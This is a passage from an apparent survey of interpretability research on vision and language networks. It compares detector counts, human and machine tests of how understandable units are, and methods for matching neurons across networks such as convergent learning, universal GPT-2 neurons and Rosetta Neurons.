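The cleanest comparisons keep both the data and the architecture fixed. Bau and colleagues used the AlexNet trained on Places205 as a baseline and retrained it with different settings.

Three of the new networks differed from the baseline only in their random starting weights. They reached almost the same accuracy, 50.0%, and had similar numbers of detectors and unique detectors. Large differences between networks are therefore unlikely to be caused by the starting weights, but a difference of a few concepts means little. For instance, MIT CSAIL's *102/256 units covering 64 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* gives the count for the Places205 AlexNet at 1.2 million iterations, and the same network covered 61 concepts after another 1.2 million.

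Another variant omitted dropout, which switches off random units in each training step so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them. Although AlexNet applies dropout only to the fully connected layers after conv5, the variant without it had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors in conv5. Its accuracy fell slightly, to 49.2%.

Batch normalization had a larger effect. It rescales each unit's activations during training so that their average and spread stay similar from one batch to the next. This speeds up training, and here it raised accuracy to 50.5%, the highest of the group, but it also substantially reduced the number of unique detectors. The most accurate variant therefore had the fewest concepts aligned with single units, which is another reason not to use accuracy as a substitute for the count.

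Bau and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that batch normalization makes it easier for a layer to mix its units during training, much as a random rotation does. If so, the concepts would still be in the layer but would no longer line up with single units. Networks with batch normalization don't always have few detectors. ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161 use it throughout and have the most unique detectors of the five architectures. Perhaps other properties of these architectures outweigh its effect. Comparing a ResNet with and without batch normalization would be more informative than the AlexNet result alone.

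### Detectors and accuracy on new tasks

Developers often reuse a trained network's activations for a new task, and Bau and colleagues examined whether networks with more object detectors are more useful for this. They ran new images through each network, recorded the activations of the last convolutional layer, and trained a simple linear classifier on them. The first test used action40, photographs of people doing 40 different things. Zhou and colleagues added the scene collections indoor67 and sun397 and the object collection caltech256. Networks with more unique object detectors tended to reach higher accuracy.

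This correlation may exist only because the supervised and self-supervised networks form two separate clusters, with the supervised ones higher on both measures. Such a gap can produce a correlation even if there is none within either cluster. The supervised cluster also includes the deepest architectures, which may do better on new tasks for reasons unrelated to how well single units match concepts.

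One exception is action40, where the ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet did best, although the ResNet-152 trained on Places365 has more unique object detectors. The networks trained on Places did better on the two scene collections, and those trained on ImageNet did better on caltech256. Bau and colleagues conclude that accuracy on a new task depends on both how many concepts a network detects and which ones.

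### Vision transformers

In a convolutional network, a unit in an early layer receives input from only a small part of the image, which limits it to simple patterns. In a vision transformer, attention can bring in information from the whole image in the first block, so even the earliest units could in principle detect objects. Dorszewski and colleagues used CLIP-Dissect to test whether they do.

They compared four transformers with the same architecture: 12 blocks, with 768 neurons in the final MLP layer of each. The four differ in their training:

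- The supervised transformer learned to classify images from ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet.
- DINOv2 learned without labels from 142 million images. Its training rewards consistent outputs for different crops and views of the same image.
- CLIP learned to match images from the internet with the texts that accompany them.
- MAE, or Masked Autoencoder, learned to fill in missing parts of images.

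Dorszewski and colleagues also analysed a ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on the usual 1,000 ImageNet categories. Their probe dataset of 113,305 images combined Broden with 50,000 images from ImageNet. Only 1,450 words from CLIP-Dissect's default list appeared as labels for neurons that passed the cut-off. The team sorted these words into categories such as colours, objects and activities, with some help from chatbots.

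All four transformers progress similarly from simple to complex concepts. Early layers have fewer than 100 different concepts, and late layers have about twice as many. The supervised transformer tends to have the most and MAE the fewest. Early layers have fewer concepts because many of their neurons share a label, not because fewer neurons are labelled. In the first layer of the supervised transformer, 19 neurons have the label "green", while in late layers a concept usually appears only once or twice.

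Colours are the largest category in the first layer and almost disappear by the last. Textures and materials are common in the early and middle layers, and objects, animals and plants dominate the late ones. The images that activate each neuron most strongly also tend to become more complex in later layers. Dorszewski and colleagues estimated this complexity with a separate network trained on human ratings, and found that it rises steadily through three of the transformers. In DINOv2 it peaks in the middle layers, dips, and rises again at the end.

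ResNet-50 has the same overall progression, although its middle layers contain more texture units and fewer object units than those of the transformers. The small field of view of early convolutional units therefore can't be the only reason networks detect simple patterns first. Dorszewski and colleagues suggest that complex concepts may need several layers of computation. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) labelled features from sparse autoencoders instead of single neurons, and also found a progression through the layers like the one in convolutional networks.

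Some differences between the transformers are consistent with how they were trained. In CLIP's late layers, about a quarter of the labelled neurons have labels for activities, such as "golf" or "cooking", which captions often mention. In MAE's middle layers, almost half of the labelled neurons have labels for textures and materials, and the older self-supervised networks also had many texture detectors. But in DINOv2, which was also trained without labels, the share of neurons with object labels rises steeply in the last layer. The 2017 finding that self-supervised networks have few object detectors therefore doesn't hold for all self-supervised training. As in the earlier comparisons, the models differ in both training data and task, so the study can't separate the effects of the two.

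### Why the transformer study does not rank the models

Dorszewski and colleagues use each layer's average score as its cut-off, so a similar share of neurons passes in every transformer. This cut-off is useful for comparing categories, but it removes most of the information about which model has more neurons with a clear meaning.

Suppose the scores in one layer are spread evenly between 0.10 and 0.20, and those in another between 0.20 and 0.30. The averages are 0.15 and 0.25, so half the neurons pass in each layer, even though every neuron in the second layer has a better label than every neuron in the first. With a fixed cut-off of 0.16, which Oikarinen and Weng proposed, 40% of the neurons in the first layer and all of those in the second would pass.

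The average cut-off is higher for DINOv2 (0.21) than for the other three transformers (0.17). Even so, between 40% and 43% of neurons pass in each of the four transformers, and 44% pass in the last layer of ResNet-50. Dorszewski and colleagues acknowledge that DINOv2 would stand out as having more concepts if the cut-off were fixed. The finding that the supervised transformer has the most concepts is therefore partly a result of the method. The progression from colours to objects is more reliable, since they report that the analysis of categories shows the same pattern with a fixed cut-off.

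A fixed cut-off would not settle the ranking either. A high score means that CLIP matches a word well to a neuron's top images, which may be easier for some kinds of concept than for others. Width would again affect any comparison with ResNet-50, which has 893 labelled units in its last layer, while the transformers have a little over 300 in each layer.

### Dissecting newer models

Later studies have extended these methods to other modern networks, and some of their results make comparisons between architectures look less certain. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) tested how much the labels depend on the choice of probe images. It applied Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect to a ResNet-50, a ViT-B/16 vision transformer, and ConvNeXt-Base, a newer convolutional network. To use Network Dissection on the transformer, it arranged the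 patch activations by their positions in the image, which produces a map like that of a convolutional channel.

The test repeats the labelling with different random samples of the probe images and records how often a neuron gets its most common label. With CLIP-Dissect, the figure was 66.9% for ResNet-50, 53.7% for ConvNeXt-Base and 51.2% for ViT-B/16. About three different labels covered 90% of the results for ResNet-50, compared with almost six for each of the other two. With Network Dissection, label stability also varied a lot between architectures, but the transformer had the most stable labels. Some of the alternative labels may be near-synonyms, which would matter little. But if labels are less stable in one architecture than in another, that instability may partly explain a difference in the number of unique labels.

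The restriction to single units is another limitation. In a blind comparison in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, people found sparse-autoencoder features easier to interpret than raw neurons in every layer. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, apply Network Dissection to directions they learn from a layer's activations rather than to single units.

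Learned features also give newer evidence on how training shapes a network's concepts. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trained one dictionary on several vision models and looked for features specific to one of them. Those specific to DINOv2 include objects at different depths in a scene, surfaces that slope uphill, and the corners and top faces of box-shaped objects. Two others distinguish views from the left and from the right. The paper connects these features with DINOv2's training, which rewards consistency across views of an image. SigLIP, which was trained on images paired with text, has features that respond both to a thing and to its written name.

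As with the sound and colorization networks, the explanation was proposed after the features were found, and DINOv2 also differs from the other models in its training data. But the result points to a gap in the earlier counts. Broden has no labels for depth or viewpoint, and a list of single words describes them poorly, so a count based on either vocabulary will miss much of what is distinctive about DINOv2.

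*LINE* (2026) uses a language model to propose and refine descriptions of neurons in vision networks, including ViT-B/16 and DINOv2's successor, DINOv3. It can write its own descriptions, so it does not depend on a fixed list of concepts. This makes the labels more flexible but unique detectors harder to count, because two differently worded descriptions can refer to the same concept.

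## Asking people which networks have understandable units

Network Dissection, CLIP-Dissect and the 2014 study all attach words to units, so their results depend on which words are available. Another approach tests whether people can predict when a unit will be active. If they can, the unit responds to something people recognise, even if it has no name. Units in newer and deeper networks are no easier to predict than units in older ones, which seems to contradict the detector counts.

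### The two-choice test

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski et al., 2020) introduced the test. In the version that later studies use, a participant sees nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly. The participant also sees two new images, one from each end of the unit's range, and picks the one that activates the unit more. The unit's score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives 0.5 on average. If people either recognise the pattern or guess, a score of 0.8 means that they recognise it 60% of the time and guess correctly in half of the remaining 40%.

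Borowski and colleagues studied which images best explain a unit. Some were synthetic images, made by starting from noise and repeatedly changing the pixels to raise the unit's activation. With these, participants were right 82% of the time. With ordinary photographs, they were more accurate, faster and more confident.

### Nine networks

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used the test to find out whether larger networks or larger training sets make units easier to understand. There was some reason to expect that they would, because a larger network has more units and so less need for superposition, and earlier work had found that training on more data makes a network's decisions more like those of people.

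The researchers compared nine networks, ranging in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and others on 400 million captioned images. They chose 767 units, each time picking a layer at random and then a unit within it, so that the wide late layers did not dominate the sample. They collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks, and about 30 people judged each unit.

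With photographs as the reference images, participants were right about 80% of the time for every network. Most differences between networks were not statistically significant, and ConvNeXt-B and the standard vision transformer scored lower than GoogLeNet, the oldest of the nine. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85% but was unrelated to these scores. The sample was only large enough to reliably detect differences of around ten percentage points or more, so the study rules out a large benefit from scale but could have missed a small one.

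The 80% also comes from an easy version of the task, in which the two new images are among the most extreme in ImageNet. For two of the networks, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel repeated the test with less extreme new images, taken from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations, but kept the same reference images. Accuracy dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile. With synthetic reference images, it fell almost to chance. The units that scored best in the easy version did not always score well in the harder ones.

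The harder versions would be unfair if units responded to one thing at their peak and another at moderate strength, since the reference images would then show the wrong pattern. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found that the distribution of activations tapers off smoothly, with no separate peak for the strongest images. This makes such a split less likely but doesn't rule it out, because two patterns can produce overlapping ranges of activation. Either way, people who have seen a unit's top images can predict little of its behaviour on other images. CLIP-Dissect's labels have a similar limit.

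### A machine in place of the participants

Human tests are too expensive for whole networks. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues replaced the participants with a program that picks whichever new image looks more like one of the strongly activating images. Its choices matched people's fairly well in the early layers of a ResNet-50 but less well in later ones.

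Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, improved on this with DreamSim, a model of image similarity whose developers had adjusted it to match human judgements. Let *E*⁺ and *E*⁻ be the strongly and weakly activating reference images, and *q*⁺ and *q*⁻ the two new images. The average similarity between an image *q* and a set *E* is *s*(*q*, *E*). The estimated probability of a correct choice is

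*p* = σ(α[(*s*(*q*⁺, *E*⁺) − *s*(*q*⁺, *E*⁻)) − (*s*(*q*⁻, *E*⁺) − *s*(*q*⁻, *E*⁻))])

The first difference measures how much better *q*⁺ fits the strong group than the weak one, and the second does the same for *q*⁻. The function σ turns the result into *p*, a number between 0 and 1 that equals 0.5 when the two differences are equal. The constant α controls how quickly *p* moves away from 0.5 and is the only number the team fitted to human data, using 5% of the tested units. The unit's machine interpretability score is the average of *p* over 20 sets of images.

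Across networks, the average machine score has a correlation of 0.98 with the average human score. For individual units the correlation is 0.80, close to the maximum of about 0.82 possible with only 30 or so answers per unit. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel also tested the score's predictions on new units from GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50, choosing the 42 with the highest and the 42 with the lowest machine scores in each. The predicted averages were 0.99 for the easiest units in both networks, and 0.63 and 0.59 for the hardest. When 236 people then took the test, their scores were close to these predictions.

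### Ranking 835 networks

With the machine score, the team could rank 835 networks by the average over all their units, more than 70 million in total. The averages range from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet has the highest. The best units score about 0.95 in almost every network, so the averages differ mostly because of the worst units. The networks with the most uneven scores contain a distinct group of units that score only slightly above 0.5 and whose top images have almost nothing recognisable in common.

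More accurate networks tend to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5 between ImageNet accuracy and the average score. The nine-network study had found no such relation for photographs, but nine networks are too few to reliably detect a correlation of this size.

Several properties of layers are also associated with the score:

- **Type.** Linear and convolutional layers score higher than normalisation layers. The differences are small, but a network's rank can depend partly on its mix of layers.
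- **Position.** Scores start high, fall over the first fifth of the network, rise steadily, and drop again in the last tenth.
- **Width.** Layers that are wide relative to the rest of their network score higher. This is what superposition would predict. But width often increases with depth, and the analysis does not separate the two.

The human check covers only nine of these networks. For the others, the ranking relies on DreamSim continuing to judge similarity as people do.

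### A shortcut in the test

Participants can sometimes choose correctly without understanding the unit. If the weakly activating images all show corn and one of the new images also shows corn, the other new image is probably the right answer. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by replacing the strongly activating images with images from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about it. Participants should then have been right half the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

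In the original test, the ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines, which puts the transformer ahead, at about 26 points above its baseline compared with 23 for the ResNet-50. However, the ResNet-50's higher baseline also leaves it less room to improve. Dividing each gain by the room available gives about 0.57 for both (23/40 and 26.4/46.4). The control therefore shows that the original three-point gap means little, but it is weak evidence that the transformer's units are easier to understand. The machine score has the same weakness, because it also rises when images are unlike the weak group.

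### Neurons and learned directions

Scores for single neurons may also misrepresent networks that spread a pattern across many units. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, tested this with 481 people, using a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16. For each of 80 neurons per network, they took the 300 images that activated it most and broke down its layer's activations on those images into ten directions. They compared the neuron with the direction that was most often the strongest. In two of their three experiments, they limited the shortcut by choosing weakly activating images from the same categories as the strongly activating ones, or from related categories.

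In those experiments, participants scored 76.2% for the ResNet-50's neurons and 77.1% for the VGG-16's, which is not a significant difference. For the learned directions, they scored 85.1% for the ResNet-50 and 81.5% for the VGG-16. The ResNet-50's directions are also spread over more neurons, so Colin and colleagues conclude that the network has more superposition and that tests of single neurons underestimate how understandable it is. They say their control only partly removed the shortcut.

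Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel's results suggest that how much sparse autoencoders help depends on the layer. The autoencoders gave no clear improvement in a GoogLeNet layer whose units already had an average machine score of 0.91, but they raised the score to as much as 0.92 in a ResNet-50 layer that averaged 0.85. Comparing networks by single neurons may therefore favour GoogLeNet over networks with more superposition.

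### Where a feature is active and what it represents

In their 2026 study, Colin and colleagues dropped the two-choice format and tested sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. They compared six vision transformers. Two of them, ViT-B and the smaller ViT-S, had learned to classify images from human labels. The other four (DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP) were foundation models, which developers train on broad data and then use for many tasks. All four are about the size of ViT-B.

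To compare similar features, Colin and colleagues used the same 559 ImageNet photographs for every model. For each photograph, they picked the three features from the model's last layer that contributed most to classifying it. They collected more than 15,000 responses and analysed 13,400 of them, from 377 people.

Participants saw a synthetic image for the feature, nine photographs that strongly activate it, and heatmaps of where it was active in them. In the location test, they clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. The score depends on *p*, the share of pixels with a lower heatmap value than the clicked point, and on *p*ₘ, the same share for the heatmap's mean value:

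score = 0.5 *p*/*p*ₘ if *p* < *p*ₘ, and 0.5 + 0.5(*p* − *p*ₘ)/(1 − *p*ₘ) otherwise

For example, if the mean is at the 70th percentile, a click at the 85th percentile scores 0.75 and one at the 35th scores 0.25.

In the description test, participants wrote what they thought the feature represented and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. A CLIP model scored how well each description matched the most active parts of the nine photographs, with a chance score of about 0.19. A language model rated how closely different people's descriptions of the same feature agreed.

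| Model | Location score (%) | Fit of descriptions | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models score below ViT-B on location, fit and agreement. Confidence is a poor guide to understanding. Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features, even though they had the lowest location score and the least agreement.

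The size of the gap depends on how the researchers compute the heatmaps. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks against heatmaps from another method, ViT-B still came first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell below both DINOv3 and CLIP. The study also tested the features that help most in classifying ImageNet photographs, which may favour models trained to classify. Still, ViT-B also beat the foundation models when six other image-text models scored the descriptions.

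### Task performance and local activations

Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between these scores and performance on three tasks: classifying images, labelling regions, and telling which regions belong to the same object. They conclude that a model's performance is a poor predictor of how understandable its features are. But with only six models, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.8 to be significant. The correlations with classification accuracy, between −0.48 and −0.60, are about as strong as the one across 835 networks, and those with region labelling reach −0.77. These results are compatible with either no relation or a moderate tendency for more capable models to have less understandable features.

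The best predictor was how local the features are, meaning how far their activity is concentrated in a small part of the image. The measure is

*H* = (√*n* − ‖*x*‖₁/‖*x*‖₂)/(√*n* − 1)

where *n* is the number of pixels, ‖*x*‖₁ is the sum of the heatmap values, and ‖*x*‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. *H* is 0 for a uniform heatmap and 1 when all the activity is in one pixel. Across the six models, its correlation with the location score was 0.91, with the fit of descriptions 0.99, and with agreement 0.82. Colin and colleagues suggest that a small active region shows people what to look at, while a diffuse one leaves them guessing what its parts have in common. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, scored almost nine points higher than DINOv2 on location.

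The scoring rule probably doesn't create this relation. Random clicks score 0.5 on average when the heatmap's mean is at the 50th percentile, but only 0.4 when it is at the 70th, as can happen when activity is concentrated in a few places. If anything, the rule therefore gives such features lower scores.

A more serious difficulty is that another property predicts the scores almost as well. People were better at understanding models that group objects broadly as humans do, for example by treating a buffalo as more like a spider than like grass. Models that agreed with people about fine visual differences were not easier to understand. *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) draws the same distinction. Six models are too few to separate the effect of locality from that of these broad groupings. Zimmermann,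 Klein and Brendel had checked whether units with more concentrated activation maps were easier to understand and found no reliable relation, although they compared single units rather than averages for whole models.

### Why the detector counts give a different order

GoogLeNet ranks fourth of the five architectures by number of unique detectors but first of 835 networks by machine score. Both results can be right, because a network's units can be clear on average without covering a wide range of concepts.

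Suppose one layer has 100 units that all respond clearly to dogs. Another has 100 units that each respond clearly to a different concept, plus 900 units with no recognisable pattern. The first layer has one unique detector and an average two-choice score near 1. The second has 100 unique detectors, but if its unclear units score 0.5, its average is only about 0.55. The detector counts show some sign of this effect, since VGG-16 overtakes ResNet-152 when the count is divided by the number of units.

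The human studies did not count how many different patterns their units cover, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement this variety explains. Newer tools could test this. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) defines separate measures for how clear a unit's theme is and how much the units in a set duplicate one another. In *AutoPsych*, Issa, Liu and Klindt (2026) propose separate automated tests for the clarity of a single unit and the variety within a set.

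The studies also differ in which layers they used. Bau and colleagues compared last convolutional layers, while the two-choice studies sampled or averaged over layers throughout the network. Results on whether a layer's position affects its score are mixed. In the nine-network study, position had a clear effect only in the two CLIP-trained networks. In the comparison of ResNet-50 and VGG-16, learned directions became easier to understand in later layers, but the trend for neurons was weaker and not significant.

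These results do not show whether the architectures would rank differently if the two-choice test covered only their last layers. The 2026 transformer study covered only last layers, and the foundation models still scored below ViT-B. This is some evidence that the choice of layers does not fully explain the differences, although the study tested different models and examined learned features rather than units.

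The vocabulary also favours later layers in the detector counts. Among the AlexNet units with a valid human description, Zhou and colleagues found 36 colour units and two object units in the first layer, compared with 12 colour units and 114 object units in the last convolutional layer. Broden has far fewer colours than objects, so an early layer can't add many unique detectors, however clear its units are. In the two-choice test, a clear colour unit counts as much as a clear lamp unit. This difference probably helps explain why machine scores start high in the first layers while detector counts start low.

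The transformer study partly tests whether requiring people to describe features in words changes how the models rank. The location test needs no words, yet its results have a correlation of 0.84 with those of the description test across the six models. Participants could describe a feature in any words they liked, so this doesn't show how a fixed list such as Broden's would affect the ranking.

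## Matching units between networks

Two networks can have the same number of unique detectors and still detect different things. For example, one layer might have 50 detectors for animals and another 50 for furniture. The similar counts in AlexNets with different random starting weights therefore don't show that these networks learned the same concepts. To check, researchers compare the units directly. Some methods pair units that are active on the same inputs. Others place the units of many networks in one space, where units with similar concepts are close together.

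### Pairing units by correlation

Correlation matching requires no labels. Researchers run the same images or texts through two networks and record the activation of every unit at every position. If *x*₁ is the activation of a unit in one network and *x*₂ that of a unit in the other, their Pearson correlation is

ρ = E[(*x*₁ − μ₁)(*x*₂ − μ₂)] / (σ₁σ₂)

where E is the average over all inputs and positions, and μ and σ are each unit's mean and standard deviation. The correlation is 1 if the two activations always rise and fall in proportion, and 0 if they have no linear relation. It doesn't matter if one unit produces much larger numbers than the other.

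This gives a table with a row for each unit of one network and a column for each unit of the other. Turning the table into pairs requires a rule, and the choice of rule affects the result. Suppose networks A and B have three units each, with these correlations:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| A3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

A greedy rule repeatedly pairs the two units with the highest remaining correlation and removes both from the table. It pairs A1 with B1 (0.9), A3 with B3 (0.6), and A2 with B2 (0.3), for a total of 1.8. The optimal one-to-one pairing, which has the highest possible total, keeps A3 with B3 but pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 (0.8 each), for a total of 2.2.

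If units can share a partner, each A unit is paired with its best match in B. A1 and A2 are then both paired with B1, and B2 has no partner. A stricter rule, mutual nearest neighbours, keeps a pair only if each unit is the other's best match. This rule pairs A1 with B1 and A3 with B3 but leaves A2 without a partner, even though A2's correlation with B1 is 0.8.

With a cut-off of 0.5, all three of A's units match under the optimal and shared-partner rules, but only two match under the other two rules. Percentages from studies that use different rules are therefore not directly comparable.

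### Networks that differ only in their starting weights

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four slightly modified AlexNets on ImageNet from different random starting weights. All four reached 58.7% to 58.8% accuracy. Li and colleagues then compared units from the same layer in two of the networks, using ImageNet's validation images.

| Layer | Units with no match above 0.5 |
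|---|---|
| conv1 | 17% |
| conv2 | 37% |
| conv3 | 63% |
| conv4 | 92% |
| conv5 | 75% |

Some pairs were nearly identical, but most units in the later layers had no close counterpart. The results changed little when Li and colleagues replaced correlation with mutual information, which also captures non-linear relations. Seven of the eight best pairs in conv1 stayed the same.

A unit can lack a match even when the other network represents the same concept. Li and colleagues give the example of one network that covers human faces with six units and another that uses five. One-to-one pairing leaves the sixth unit with an almost unrelated partner. Letting units share a partner solves this problem, but it doesn't help when one unit in A corresponds to a sum of several units in B. If the sum has *n* uncorrelated terms with equal variance, the A unit's correlation with each of them is only 1/√*n*.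 This is 0.71 for two units and 0.5 for four, so when a concept is spread evenly over four units, none of the correlations exceeds the cut-off.

The team looked for such cases by predicting each unit in one network from a weighted sum of units in the other, with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. In conv2, the predictions used 2.5 units on average and were almost as accurate as predictions without the penalty. In conv1, they used 4.7 units, with a somewhat larger error (0.235 compared with 0.170). Many units in these layers that have no single counterpart therefore correspond to a small group of units in the other network.

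From conv3 onwards, the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and Li and colleagues could not explain why. The networks may have learned different concepts in these layers, where most object detectors are found, or the procedure may have failed to find the right weights.

### Universal neurons in language models

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, 2024) looked for matching neurons in five copies of GPT-2 medium, each trained from different random starting weights. They compared each MLP neuron in one copy with every neuron in the other four, using 100 million tokens (words or word fragments) from the Pile, a large text collection.

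With almost 100,000 candidates in each copy, even a neuron with no real counterpart will have some correlation with the best of them. Gurnee and colleagues therefore subtracted a baseline, the highest correlation after randomly mixing the neurons of each layer. A neuron's excess correlation is

(1/|*M*|) Σ (max ρ − max ρ′)

where *M* is the set of other copies, the sum runs over these copies, and ρ and ρ′ are the correlations with their original neurons and with the mixtures. If a neuron's best partners have a correlation of 0.80 and the best mixtures 0.35, the excess is 0.45. That is just below the 0.5 that Gurnee and colleagues required to call a neuron universal.

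Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed. The share was also about 1.3% in Pythia-160M, another small language model, and 4.2% in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues take this as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for analyzing most of what a language model does.

The few neurons that matched usually had a clear meaning. The most common type responds to one word or word fragment and occurs mainly in the first two layers. For 18 of the 26 letters, a universal neuron responds most strongly to the letter itself and less strongly to tokens that begin with it. Others respond to plurals, to negation, to position in the text, to a comma just before the current token, or to places in one region, such as Canada or Japan. Many have near-duplicates in the same network.

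The low percentages depend heavily on the cut-off. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) repeated the analysis on five copies of GPT-2 small, three quarters of the way through training. The share of universal neurons was 11.3% with a cut-off of 0.4, 5.7% with 0.5 and 2.4% with 0.6. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled value for the cut-off. Their requirement is also much stricter than that of Li and colleagues, because they subtract a baseline from the correlation before applying the cut-off, while Li and colleagues applied 0.5 to the correlation itself. The contrast between 83% of units in AlexNet's conv1 and 1.3% in GPT-2 medium therefore overstates the difference between the two kinds of network.

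### Matching different architectures

Each of these networks was compared with one that shares its architecture and training data, which should make matches as likely as possible. Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023) tested a harder case in *Rosetta Neurons*, using eight vision models that included convolutional networks, transformers and three image generators. The five models that take images as input had been trained with category labels, with captions or without labels.

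An image generator does not take a photograph as input, so the team recorded its activations while it produced 1,600 images and ran these images through the other models. They enlarged the smaller activation maps to match the larger ones, computed correlations between units over all images and positions, and kept pairs in which each unit was among the other's five best matches. A generator unit counted as shared only if it had a partner in every other model compared.

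After grouping near-duplicates, *Rosetta Neurons* typically found about 50 shared concepts per dataset, including the colour red, faces, and the outlines of objects. This shows that some units recur across very different networks, but the paper doesn't report what share of units matched. The matching rule also has no minimum correlation. The highest value in any table of correlations is always a mutual best match, so even two unrelated networks will have at least one matching pair.

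Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, added a control by applying mutual matching to untrained networks with random weights. They found few matches and no consistent increase with network size, whereas the number of matches in trained networks grew steadily with size. They compared language models of similar size from different families, up to 30 billion parameters, and vision models of up to 5 billion. The vision models were diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. The 2023 study had failed to match units in diffusion models, perhaps because each of their many steps depends mainly on the noisy image it receives. The 2026 study used versions that need only one step.

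The number of matches is roughly proportional to *N*^α, where *N* is the number of neurons and α is between 0.5 and 0.7. The language models range from about 40,000 neurons to 2 million. With α = 0.6, the largest would have about ten times as many matches as the smallest, but the share of neurons that match would be only about a fifth as large.

### Why the share of matches might fall

Dravid and colleagues explain the trend with a model of superposition. They rank a network's features by how much each helps reduce the network's errors, and assume that the importance of the feature at rank *r* is proportional to 1/*r*^β, with β greater than 1. Each feature has an isolation score *s*, which is high if a single neuron represents it with little interference from other features. They assume that training maximises the sum of importance × log(1 + *s*) over all features, with the total of the scores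 capped at a value proportional to *N*.

At the optimum, a small increase in isolation is equally valuable for every feature that has any isolation. This gives 1 + *s* = (*r*₀/*r*)^β, where *r*₀ is the rank at which isolation reaches zero. The sum of the scores grows in proportion to *r*₀^β, so *r*₀ grows in proportion to *N*^(1/β). If a neuron matches across networks only when its feature is well isolated, the number of matches grows at the same rate. The observed exponents correspond to values of β between about 1.4 and 2.

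The model also predicts that matched neurons become more selective in larger networks. To test this in vision models, Dravid and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated each neuron and asked whether a single visual feature explained them all. In larger networks, the answer was yes for a larger share of matched neurons and a smaller share of unmatched ones. Looking only at the top images can make neurons seem more selective than they are, but this should affect both groups.

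In a much stricter test, the team used a matched neuron from the language model Pythia-6.9B to pick out JavaScript functions from code in several languages. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed functions and false alarms, was 0.98 out of 1. An unmatched neuron that also activates on JavaScript scored 0.09. The matched neuron is a far more reliable detector than the AlexNet units that Gale and colleagues criticised, but it is a single, selected example.

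Matches increase with network size in DINOv2, but DINOv3 shows no clear trend. Dravid and colleagues suspect that this is because DINOv3's training keeps some of its internal representations similar to those from earlier in training. The method cannot find a concept that one of the networks spreads over many neurons, so a falling share of matches doesn't mean that larger networks have less in common overall. Crosscoders, which learn a shared dictionary of features for several models, aren't limited to single neurons.

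### How the choice of inputs affects the matches

Two units that detect different concepts can correlate because the concepts occur together in the probe dataset. If every dog in the images stands on grass, a unit that activates across the whole image when it contains a dog will correlate with one that does so when it contains grass. *Rosetta Neurons* reports a likely case, in which units in two models that seemed to detect dogs' tongues were also active on a dog whose tongue was not visible, where the tongue would normally be.

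Dravid and colleagues measured how much the matches between two vision transformers changed when they replaced real photographs with generated ones. With at least 25,000 images, the generated set produced about 93% as many matches as the real photographs. The two sets of matches had an intersection over union (IoU) of about 0.8. These figures imply that about 86% of the matches from real photographs also appeared with generated images. The effect is modest, but the generated images were meant to resemble the real ones, so a probe dataset with different subjects could change the matches more.

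### ConceptEvo's shared space

Comparing networks in pairs becomes laborious when there are many of them. Ten networks require 45 comparisons, and a study of training may involve dozens of snapshots. *Concept Evolution in Deep Learning Training* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents ConceptEvo, a method that avoids this by placing every unit in a common 30-dimensional space, so a new network has to be processed only once.

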